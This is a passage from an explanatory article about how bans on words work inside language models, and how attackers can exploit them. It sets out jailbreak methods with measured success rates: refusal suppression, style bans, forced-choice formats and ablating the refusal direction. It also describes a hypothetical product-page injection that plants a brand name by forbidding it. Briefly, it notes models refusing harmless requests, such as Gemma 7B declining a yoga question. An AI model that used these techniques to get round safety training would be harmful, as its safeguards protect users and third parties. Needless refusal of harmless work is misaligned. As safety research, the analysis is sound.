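Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads behave differently across subject areas, and that larger models have more specialised heads. An attack on a larger model might therefore need different trigger words for each subject. Such an attack would be harder to find by hand, which could partly explain why the brief attempts on Llama-2-70B and GPT-4 failed.

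In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Yan and Jia observed attention lowering the probability of both the question's subject and the answers already given. When the model lists cities in a country, for example, the country's name becomes less likely, even though no instruction forbids it. This is a useful precedent for an attack, but the suppressed words would be poor answers anyway. A better test would be to mention Los Angeles in passing in the system prompt, ask for three American cities, and see whether Los Angeles appears less often than usual.

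Research on negation gives some reason to doubt that the attack would work unchanged on newer models. In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found that inserting "not" into a question shifts the model's internal state at the last position in nearly the same direction whatever the question is about. (The average cosine similarity to the mean shift was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction.) Subtracting this shared shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The shift seems to mean something like "not the obvious answer" and isn't tied to a particular word. If newer models obey bans in the same way, an attacker would have to trigger this shift, and mentioning the right answer might have no effect.

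A stray "not" elsewhere in the prompt may not make the model suppress the right answer either. Yoon and colleagues found that the signal from "not" reaches the last position mainly through other words in the question, especially those that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". The direct path from "not" had an effect of only 1.3%. The signal from a negation in an unrelated sentence might never reach those intermediate words.

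An innocent mention of the right answer could even backfire on the attacker by making the model more likely to give it. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models and found that attention in the later layers tends to promote words associated with whatever the prompt has just negated. Blocking that attention raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. The mention would backfire where this promotion outweighs suppression.

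## When forbidding a word makes it more likely

A ban on a word usually has to name that word, and language models tend to give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Copy suppression lowers that probability. If the first effect is stronger, telling a model not to say "Paris" makes "Paris" more likely than if the prompt had never mentioned it.

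Psychologists have described a similar effect in people. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked volunteers to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. Wegner later proposed ironic process theory, in which one mental process takes effort and looks for other things to think about, while another automatically checks for the unwanted thought. The checking keeps the thought close to mind, so it returns when the effort lapses. The human evidence is weaker than the effect's fame suggests. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, a review by Niczyporuk (2025), reports that people do think of the bear less while they are trying not to, unless they are also busy with another demanding task. The rebound afterwards was no longer statistically significant when a meta-analysis corrected for small-study bias. *Reconsidering thought suppression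 and ironic processing* (Mamat, Levy and Bayley, 2024) suggests that even the effect of the second task may come from switching between tasks.

Researchers can directly measure how banning a word affects a language model by computing the word's probability with and without the ban. When the ban raises the probability, the effect is called priming.

### How often a ban on one word fails

Rana made this comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The dataset has 2,500 prompts with one obvious one-word answer each, such as "Don't count your chickens before they ___". Some are idioms, some test facts or common sense, and others describe invented scenes. Rana asked for a one-word answer to each prompt, with and without a sentence forbidding the obvious word. With the ban in place, Rana sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in total.

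The study's main quantity is semantic pressure, written P0, which is the probability that the model would say the word if nothing forbade it:

P0 = Σ_s [ Π_i p(s_i | prompt, s_1 … s_(i−1)) ] × p(the word ends | prompt, s)

The sum runs over the spellings s of the forbidden word, which differ in capitalization and in whether they have a leading space, and s_i is the i-th token of a spelling. The last factor is the probability that the token after the spelling doesn't start with a letter or digit, so that "book" isn't counted when it is the start of "bookcase".

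Rana then fitted a curve that predicts how often the model breaks the ban:

p(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For a word with a P0 of 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and the predicted violation rate is 6.5%. For a P0 of 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the predicted rate is 39%. The table compares the curve's prediction at the middle of each band with the model's actual violation rate.

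| P0 | Prompts | Observed violations | Predicted violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 903 | 43.9% | 38.6% |

The curve matches the trend but is smoother than the data. The observed rate hardly changes between the third and fourth bands, then doubles in the last band, which contains about 70% of all violations.

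On average, then, bans work, though not very well. A word that would otherwise appear in 90% of the model's answers still appears in 44% when it is banned. Its odds fall from 9 to about 0.8, or roughly 11-fold. The drop was about 1,100-fold for the Llama-2 facts, but Wang and colleagues had selected those facts for a large effect.

The lower end of the curve is more relevant to priming. The formula predicts a violation rate of 5% at a P0 of zero, and the predicted rate equals P0 at about 6%. Below that point, the curve implies that banning a word makes it more likely. This is only suggestive, because a curve fitted to the whole range can easily be off by a few percentage points at one end. The observed violation rate of 5.4% in the lowest band doesn't show whether bans have this effect either, since many prompts in that band may have a P0 well below 0.1.

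Better evidence comes from comparing each word's probability before and after the ban. The ban raised it in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. If about a quarter of bans fail, the ban raised the word's probability in roughly one prompt in six overall. Priming therefore occurs in this model, but it isn't the usual reason for a failure. In the other 73% of failures, the ban didn't lower the word's probability enough.

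### Why the priming explanation shrank

The first version of Rana's paper made a much stronger claim, attributing 87.5% of failures to priming. Its main evidence was that, when choosing its answer, the model usually attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". Rana read this as a sign that the instruction worked as a cue.

But that version didn't measure how often the same pattern occurred when the ban succeeded. The corrected version did, and found it in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so the pattern can't explain why some bans fail. It is also expected when a model obeys, since suppressor heads have to attend to a word to push it down. The first version's advice to avoid naming forbidden words rested largely on the 87.5% figure and now has less support.

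Rana also found that the original experiments had left out the model's chat formatting, and that the code for one of the causal tests had reused internal states that earlier tests had altered. Rana reran everything with corrected code.

The new results point instead to the contest in the last layers, where attention pushes against the forbidden word and feed-forward networks push for it. Rana measured how much the attention heads and the feed-forward network in the final layer each added to the forbidden word's logit, for prompts with a P0 of at least 0.8:

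| | Attention | Feed-forward network | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban succeeded (465 prompts) | −1.18 | +9.66 | +8.48 |
| Ban failed (438 prompts) | −0.78 | +12.43 | +11.65 |

The feed-forward network accounts for 2.77 (87%) of the 3.17 difference between the sums. Failures thus seem to happen mostly when this network promotes the word unusually strongly, and partly because attention suppresses the word slightly less. In Llama-2, by contrast, some feed-forward networks helped suppress the word.

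These figures are correlations, so Rana also ran a patching test, which takes the internal state from a run without the ban and inserts it, one layer at a time, into a run with the ban. Swapping any one of the first 18 of the model's 28 layers changed the word's probability by less than one percentage point. The last two layers mattered most when the ban had succeeded, and swapping either one raised the word's probability by 24 to 38 points, as expected if the state in those layers carries the suppression.

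When the ban had failed, the same swap lowered the word's probability by 11 to 14 points. In those cases the ban had made the word more likely, which is priming. This result suggests a larger role for priming than the 27% figure does, probably because of how Rana chose the prompts. The patching test used 50 prompts from each band of P0, so it gave much more weight to words the model was unlikely to say anyway. A ban on such a word can hardly fail unless something raises the word's probability.

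### Planting a word by forbidding it

An attacker could try to exploit priming by forbidding the word they want a model to say. For instance, a kettle seller could add a line to a product page telling AI shopping assistants not to mention the kettle's brand, hoping that they will mention it. A person checking the page might take the line for a restriction and not suspect advertising.

This attack is an inference from Rana's results, which come from one small model giving one-word answers. They also suggest that the attack would be unreliable. By the fitted curve, a word the model would almost never say appears about once in 20 answers after a ban, but a word it would often say becomes rarer, so an attacker who misjudged P0 would suppress their own brand. An attacker with a copy of the model could probably improve the odds by testing many phrasings beforehand and keeping those that raise the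 word's probability. Ordering the model to say the word would usually still be simpler. A planted ban makes more sense where a filter removes direct orders, or where the attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Other evidence suggests that naming a word in a ban usually helps the defender. In the Taboo experiments of *Don't Say It!*, Gemma 3 4B broke the rules far less often when the prompt listed the forbidden words, complying on 91.2% of cards. Weakening the forbidden concepts inside the model without naming them in the prompt achieved only 55.7% compliance. If priming were the dominant effect of naming a word, the second method should have done better. The game is a demanding test because the forbidden words are the ones a player would most naturally use. However, the Taboo models could write whole sentences, while Qwen had to answer in one word.

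### Weakening a ban with distracting text

Ironic process theory predicts that suppression fails when the mind is busy, and Mann and colleagues tested whether the same happens in language models. They built 5,000 prompts that give a topic, forbid a word and then continue with up to 1,024 tokens of either text related to the topic, grammatical filler, or repetition of the surrounding content. They measured how likely the forbidden word was to come next in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

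They report a strong rebound in most of the models. Averaged over the range of lengths, the rebound in Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 2.83 bits with related text, 2.58 with filler and 0.31 with repetition. Each bit is a doubling of the word's probability. Related text produced more rebound than repetition in seven of the nine models. gpt-oss-20b showed almost no rebound with any kind of text.

But the word "rebound" is misleading here because of the baseline. Mann and colleagues define it as

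Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(X | ℓ) − average log₂ p(X | longest texts)

where X is the forbidden word and ℓ is the amount of distracting text. Both terms come from prompts that contain the ban. Suppose a word has a probability of 1/16 right after the ban and 1/1,024 after the longest text. The formula gives a rebound of 6 bits, even if the word would have been twice as likely at both points without any ban. Words that appeared recently are generally more likely than words from a thousand tokens ago, so a prompt that merely mentioned X might well produce the same curve. To detect priming, one would have to compare prompts of the same length with and without the ban. Mann and colleagues define such a score, but their main results use the other baseline.

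The effect of the text's length is also unclear. Mann and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that rebound grows with longer distractors. Yet with related text, the rebound in every model fell to half its peak within the first 5% to 20% of the range. Another version of the abstract omits the claim about length but keeps the finding about the type of text. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2, were also not trained to follow instructions, so one wouldn't expect them to treat a ban as an instruction.

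A study of AI agents is more relevant to an attacker who wants to weaken somebody else's ban. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a fault in a fictional web application. Early in the conversation, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five banned something, such as bullet points or the word "however". Across 4,416 trials, Gamage asked for a detailed report after 5 to 25 turns and checked it against the rules.

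Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, although it included the incident number every time. Compliance with the ban fell without any attack, as the conversation got longer.

In some trials, Gamage also tried to speed this up by giving the model descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. An attacker who can register tools with an agent could add such descriptions without writing any instructions. At turn 5, the descriptions cut compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% in Mistral Large 3 and from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5. By turn 25 they made almost no difference, because both models were already breaking the ban. In these two models, the extra tools seem to cause an earlier start to a failure that a long conversation would cause anyway.

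Both the content and the length of the added text matter. Gamage compared the cloud tools with neutral descriptions of roughly the same length in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the cloud tools accounted for 62% of the effect in Gemini and all of it in Llama. This fits Mann and colleagues' finding that related text interferes more than repetition does.

So an attacker can weaken a ban with harmless text, at least in some models and for some formatting rules. The effect isn't general:

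- The ban on "however" held in 90% to 100% of trials at every length, in all four models for which Gamage recorded each rule separately. Most of the decay came from the ban on bullet points.
- Gemma 4 31B almost never broke any rule, with or without the extra tools.
- GPT-4.1 broke at least one rule in 33% of trials with the extra tools and 3% without them at turn 25, but at turn 20 the figures were 7% and 33%. With 30 trials per condition, some of this is probably noise.

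Semantic pressure could plausibly explain the first of these. A model writing a detailed incident report is strongly inclined to use bullet points, but it can easily do without "however". If so, distracting text would mainly weaken bans on things the model is already inclined to do. Gamage did not measure P0, though, and the model may instead be imitating an earlier reply in the conversation that used bullet points.

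Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as a ban on bullet points and might decay in the same way, but the experiments did not test a password ban. Safety training may also reinforce a password ban, while it doesn't reinforce a ban on bullet points.

### Traces of a forbidden concept

Even when a model obeys a ban on a word, its internal state may keep traces of the concept that an attacker can use. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* studied 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. It used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to estimate from a model's internal state whether a concept is present. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average probe score was 0.90 when the prompt asked the model to include the concept, 0.83 when it banned the concept and 0.14 when it did not mention the concept.

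The forbidden concept thus stays almost as visible inside the model as a requested one. This is expected, because the probes were reading the positions where the prompt names it. A second test gives stronger evidence, because its ban described the concept without naming it, for example as a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The average score across layers was still 0.55, compared with 0.14 for prompts without the concept. The researchers acknowledge that neither result is a full white bear effect, because in most comparisons a ban left the concept weaker than a request did.

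An attacker who sees only the output needs the banned concept to appear there, and the researchers in this study found little sign that it did. They scored how close each text was in meaning to the concept. Compared with prompts that didn't mention the concept, banning it raised the average score by about 0.01, while asking for it raised the score by 0.12. Banning something unrelated, such as flowers, raised the score by 0.024, so the small increase from banning the concept could be an effect of having any ban in the prompt.

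The study also reports that no text named a banned concept outright, but the researchers excluded texts that did so from this analysis. The analysis kept 375 of the 408 texts written under a direct ban. If all 33 missing texts had named the concept, the true rate would be 8%, not much below the 10% for prompts without a ban.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) found much clearer leakage in stories. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story on any subject. A second model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

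No story contained its secret word, but for five of the seven models the guesser was right in 64% to 79% of trials. The secret tended to shape the setting. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

Holtzman and West then tried a stronger instruction, telling the model to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. For six of the seven models, the guesser now did worse than chance, because the stories had moved unusually far from the secret. When told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a furious man smashing plates and driving too fast. An attacker who knows this can reverse the guesses, which raises the guesser's score from 8.8% to 91.2% for GPT-5.4 and to between 70% and 79% for the other five models. Only DeepSeek V3.2's stories didn't help the guesser, whose score was close to 50%.

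This is the most thoroughly tested of the three uses of a ban, but the test made the attacker's task easy in several ways:

- The guesser already had the secret word and only had to match it to a story. When it had to name the word itself, with up to 20 tries, it succeeded in 45 of 210 cases under the ordinary ban and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.
- Reversing the guesses helps only if the attacker knows which kind of instruction the model received. They might work this out by giving the same model secrets of their own and seeing which way its stories lean.
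- The model needs room to make choices. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets.

An attacker can match a text to its secret without using the model that wrote it. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself.

Seeing many outputs also helps the attacker. When told to hide a secret, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, across different secrets. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. Nobody could have guessed the word from that story alone, but someone who had read the others might notice that the lighthouse was missing.

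The leak comes from having the word in the prompt at all, and a ban usually reduces it without removing it. When Holtzman and West gave models the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser scored 97% to 100% for four of the five models they tested this way. The ordinary ban lowered the score by 20 to 27 points for three of those and took the fourth, GPT-5.4, from 99% to slightly below chance. The score for Opus, the fifth model, was 78% with or without the ban.

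Holtzman and West suggest that a company's assistant could give away a real secret in the same way. In their hypothetical example, which they did not test, an assistant told not to mention that its company is short of capital writes a report on something else and keeps using phrases about running out of money. The secrets they did test were single English words in very short prompts, where little else could influence the story. A real system prompt contains much more text, which might obscure the traces of any one secret.

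## Prohibitions that rule out refusing

Refusal suppression bans the usual ways of declining a harmful request, and it works when the model obeys those bans. The California Attack, by contrast, works because the model mistakenly suppresses a word that nobody banned. Wei and colleagues introduced refusal suppression in 2023 to illustrate their idea of competing objectives.

### Competing objectives

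The goals of predicting text, following instructions and refusing harmful requests are usually compatible. When a user asks for a soup recipe in four lines, one reply can satisfy all three. Wei and colleagues looked for prompts that make these goals conflict, so that a safe reply would have to break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

They trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. Their example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose training roughly maximised

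reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

The reward estimates how much people would approve of a reply, including whether it is safe. The other two terms, weighted by the positive numbers β and γ, keep the model close to its earlier behaviour and good at predicting ordinary text. Training can therefore produce a slightly less safe model if that model does better on the other terms. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger model would face the same trade-off.

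"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also describes mismatched generalization, a cause of jailbreaks in which a model has abilities that its safety training didn't cover. For instance, a model may be able to read requests in an unusual encoding but have learned to refuse only plain ones. Refusal suppression is written in plain language, so competing objectives explain it better.

### How the bans work

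The rules forbid apologies, disclaimers, negative remarks about the subject and several common words that refusals tend to contain. They don't mention safety, and a user could sensibly attach most of them to a harmless question. Wei and colleagues explain their effect in two steps:

1. Because the model has learned to follow instructions, it lowers the probability of words that typically begin a refusal. Other openings become more likely.
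2. Once an answer has begun, the model tends to continue it, because an abrupt reversal would be rare in the text it learned from.

The first step is ordinary word suppression, and its success depends on how strongly the words are suppressed. Suppose that all openings that lead to a refusal have a combined probability of 98%, or odds of 49 to 1. An 11-fold cut in the odds, about what Rana found for the most likely words in Qwen2.5, would still leave refusals at 82%. A 100-fold cut would lower them to 33%. The same bans could therefore fail on a request the model is very likely to refuse and succeed on one it is less likely to refuse.

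The bans can also fail when the next most likely opening is another refusal. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 received the rules along with a question about its favourite adult websites. It declined without using any of the forbidden words, beginning its reply with "Being an AI language model" instead of the usual "As an AI language model".

### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 32 harmful requests. Half were examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the rest came from Anthropic's records of people trying to break its models. The test was fairly hard because examples like these had informed the models' safety training. The researchers had each model choose its most likely token at every step and labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful, on-topic answer.

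| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| The same rules as permissions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Style bans | 22% | 25% | 69% |

The third row is a control that replaces the prohibitions with permissions on the same subjects, for example by inviting the model to consider apologising. Across the three models, the attack succeeded in 22 of 96 attempts with the prohibitions and in none with the permissions. The prohibitions therefore cause the failure, rather than the mere mention of apologies and disclaimers. Permission to apologise may itself encourage a refusal, but this can't explain the difference, because the models also refused almost every request when there were no rules.

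The style bans covered things like long words and punctuation, and never mentioned refusing. Wei and colleagues propose that models write their refusals in a formal, professional style, so a ban on long words makes the usual refusal hard to produce. Another possible explanation is that any list of strict rules makes a model concentrate on following instructions.

Another of the study's controls helps to separate these explanations. It told the model to start its reply with "Hello!", which a refusal can easily do. This succeeded on 6% of requests with GPT-4, 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with Claude. A harmless instruction seems to have little effect unless it gets in the way of refusing. A stricter test would use a list of bans that a normal refusal already satisfies, such as a ban on mentioning giraffes, but none of the 30 types of prompt in the study did this.

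With only 32 requests, small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4's 25% represents eight requests, and the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 42%. The results don't show whether refusal suppression works better than style bans on GPT-4 or Claude. On those two models, combining refusal suppression with other attacks did better than using it alone, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo the combinations almost never worked.

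In a larger test, style bans were more successful overall than refusal suppression. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried many of the same attacks on four open models, using 352 harmful requests and other language models as judges. Refusal suppression succeeded on 84% of requests with Vicuna 13B, 72% with Vicuna 7B, 47% with Qwen1.5 14B and 32% with MPT 7B. Style bans succeeded on 83% to 86% with every model. A filter that looks for instructions not to apologise or refuse would miss style bans.

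### Why the first few words matter so much

The second step of the explanation assumes that a model rarely switches to refusing after starting a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give a reason in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

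Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues took the base versions of both model families, which had no safety training, and had them continue from the opening words of a refusal. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama-2, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the words supplied.

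So a model without safety training can behave almost as safely as a trained one if its reply starts with a refusal. Safety training could get most of its benefit by making those opening words likely and leaving the rest alone. To check whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models at each position of a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_w p_trained(w) × log( p_trained(w) / p_base(w) )

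The sum runs over every possible next token w, and D is zero when both models give identical predictions. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Late in a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much the same tokens as the base model.

Training methods explain how this could happen. People who write example replies for a model to imitate have little reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies and training adjusts it according to their scores. If the model already opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

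Qi and colleagues also tested the recovery directly by starting the reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful replies rose from almost zero to over 50%. Refusal suppression can't supply these tokens, but if its bans lead the model to write a compliant opening itself, the same weakness applies.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found attention heads that contribute to this tendency to continue. They studied a jailbreak that places a phrase inviting continuation just after the end of the user's message. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded more often when they switched off some heads, which they call safety heads, and less often when they switched off others, which they call continuation heads. On one set of requests, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five lowered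 the attack's success rate from 16% to 4.4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

This is good causal evidence that the two tendencies compete inside the model. It supports the account of refusal suppression less directly, because the researchers used a different attack and generated only 32 tokens per reply. The heads could mainly affect how an answer opens and have less influence on whether the model stops later.

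A model that continues a harmful answer may still recognise the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of this recognition inside the model grow stronger as the answer gets longer. The weakness is also avoidable, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made safety training reach much further into the reply by reordering the training examples.

### The refusal direction

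The bans act on words, but a model's decision to refuse can also be measured before it writes anything. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found it in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Andy Arditi, the lead author, also argued that the California Attack has an explanation.

They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just before the reply. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate for the refusal direction:

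r = (average state on harmful instructions) − (average state on harmless instructions)

Every combination of layer and token position gives a different candidate, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. To remove the direction from a state x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In two dimensions, if r̂ is the horizontal axis and x is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4). The rest of the state is unchanged.

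Normally the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the direction removed at every layer and position, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction increased refusals. Gemma 7B, for example, then declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Later work suggests that treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. In all eight models tested in *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025), removing up to seven directions defeated refusal more often than removing one. Arditi and colleagues' results also varied with the prompt. Permanently removing the direction from Llama-2 7B let 79.9% of harmful requests through without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the model's default one. Something besides this direction must have supported refusal when the default prompt was present.

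Bans on refusing might work by weakening this signal. Ball and colleagues measured activation along a very similar direction, also computed from harmful and harmless requests, at the end of the user's message. For most of their models, successful jailbreaks lowered this activation. However, the attacks that lowered it most weren't the ones that succeeded most often. One role-play attack barely changed it in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests.

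They also computed the average change in the model's internal state when they added the refusal suppression rules to a request. They then applied this change while the model processed harmful requests without the rules. Depending on the model, 41% to 87% of these requests succeeded, compared with 0% to 19% for a random change of the same size.

This complicates Wei and colleagues' first step. If the bans only made the model avoid particular words, they would matter when it generated its opening. But Ball and colleagues took their measurement before the reply began, and the change worked even though the prompt no longer named any forbidden words. The bans seem to make the model more compliant in general, perhaps in addition to suppressing specific words.

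### Whether different attacks share a mechanism

Ball and colleagues found some support for the idea that all jailbreaks work by the same internal change, in which case a defence against one might stop the rest. They subtracted the change associated with refusal suppression while running other attacks that had previously succeeded. Only 0% to 5% of those attacks still worked, depending on the model, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random change. The changes associated with different attacks pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

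Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 kinds of attack and ran them on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained probes to predict from the model's state at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, against 50% for guessing.

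The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful kinds of attack, trained the probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing for individual attacks. The probes transferred better only on a Mistral model without explicit safety training. The researchers infer that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that their probes may have missed a shared feature.

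These findings can both be right if attacks reach the same final stage by different routes. Refusal suppression and a role-play prompt might both weaken the signal to refuse, one by banning refusals and the other by making the request look like fiction. Subtracting the change caused by either attack would then push the model back towards refusing and block both. But a probe trained on role-play might learn to detect a convincing story, which wouldn't help it assess a list of bans. On this view, Ball and colleagues found a stage at which many attacks can be blocked, but their result doesn't show that the attacks have a common cause.

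More recent work also suggests that jailbreaks succeed in several ways. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of internal changes that would make a model refuse a particular successful jailbreak. In a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. They chose the changes separately for each prompt because the same attack may work differently on requests about violence and requests about hacking.

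Kumar and Ahuja also review evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In one study they cite, the model still registered the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This fits refusal suppression well, since its rules don't disguise the request.

An attack can also carry over from one model to another. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that this is more likely when the two models represent prompts in similar ways. An attacker could therefore use an open model to develop a set of bans, then try them on a closed one.

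### Does the conflict persist in newer models?

Wei and colleagues predicted that scale alone would not remove competing objectives, and their own results partly support this. Refusal suppression succeeded almost as often on GPT-4 (25%) as on GPT-3.5 Turbo (28%), even though OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. However, the success rate of style bans fell from 69% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 22% on GPT-4.

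Fixed attack prompts have since become much less effective. In Kirch and colleagues' experiments, which included many attacks from the 2023 study, the median attack succeeded on 2% to 10% of requests for four of the five models and on 26% for the Mistral model. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that competing-objectives prompts, including reminders to be helpful by not refusing, generally had limited effect on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku unless someone had first fine-tuned the model to be vulnerable.

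*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) is the most extensive recent test. It used 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply harmful. Fixed templates, such as role-play and encoded text, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Refusal suppression wasn't among the templates, but several of them resemble attacks that worked on GPT-4 in 2023, so a fixed list of prohibitions would probably do badly too.

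Attacks that adapt to the model's replies succeeded more often. When another language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on the target's replies, 8.5% of the requests succeeded against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1. Such an attacker could try bans on refusing among other tactics and keep whichever wording worked.

Newer models weren't always safer. Persuasive rewording without feedback succeeded on 0.4% of requests with Fable 5 but on 7.6% with its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

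More capable models can be easier to attack. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) describes a complex prompt that worked on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, while several weaker models failed to follow its instructions well enough to produce anything harmful. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted it, but they also refused many harmless requests.

The prediction about scale has therefore held up only in a limited sense. A fixed prompt that worked on a quarter of requests in 2023 would now probably fail on nearly all of them, but people can still get harmful answers from the strongest models. Size may not be the reason for the improvement, because developers have also changed how they train models and added separate filters. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same safety training and compare how often bans on refusing succeed.

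Some recent models also resist suppression instructions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave six models 100 prompts that told them to suppress their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 objected but completed the task in 17 cases and refused in 8. GPT-5 objected but complied in 5 and refused in 16. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3.7-Max and Llama 3.3 70B, resisted only once in 400 attempts. These prompts banned reasoning rather than refusals, but a model that questions why a user wants to forbid something should be harder to attack with a list of bans.

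## Answer formats and unrelated tasks that leave no room for refusal

A prompt can leave no room for refusal by restricting the answer format, without explicitly forbidding a refusal. Suppose a model has to answer A, B, C or D to a question on a catering form about which of four dishes is safe for someone with a nut allergy. If all four contain nuts, the right answer is "none of them", but a model that keeps to the format has to pick one anyway. Similarly, an attacker can pose a harmful question with four harmful options, so that every allowed answer is harmful even though the prompt doesn't mention apologies or disclaimers.

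This kind of question is called a forced choice. Like refusal suppression, it exploits competing objectives, but it contains no list of bans for a filter to find. Exams, surveys and moderation tools also use this format. A forced choice is only an instruction, so the model can still break the format and decline. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that software that restricts which tokens a model may output can have a similar effect.

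### One question in seven formats

Chen and colleagues measured how much the format matters. They wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, each with four harmful options, and translated them into English. The questions are split equally among public disorder, deceiving institutions, violence, property crime and fraud, and invasion of privacy. They put each question to 14 models in seven formats with progressively more requirements. They ran Qwen3-8B both with and without written reasoning, giving 15 sets of results.

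The table shows the average severe success rate. This is their stricter measure, which leaves out bare choices, warnings and generic explanations.

| Format | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Question with four options | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| The same, labelled as multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Pick the likeliest option | 35.4% | 33.4% |
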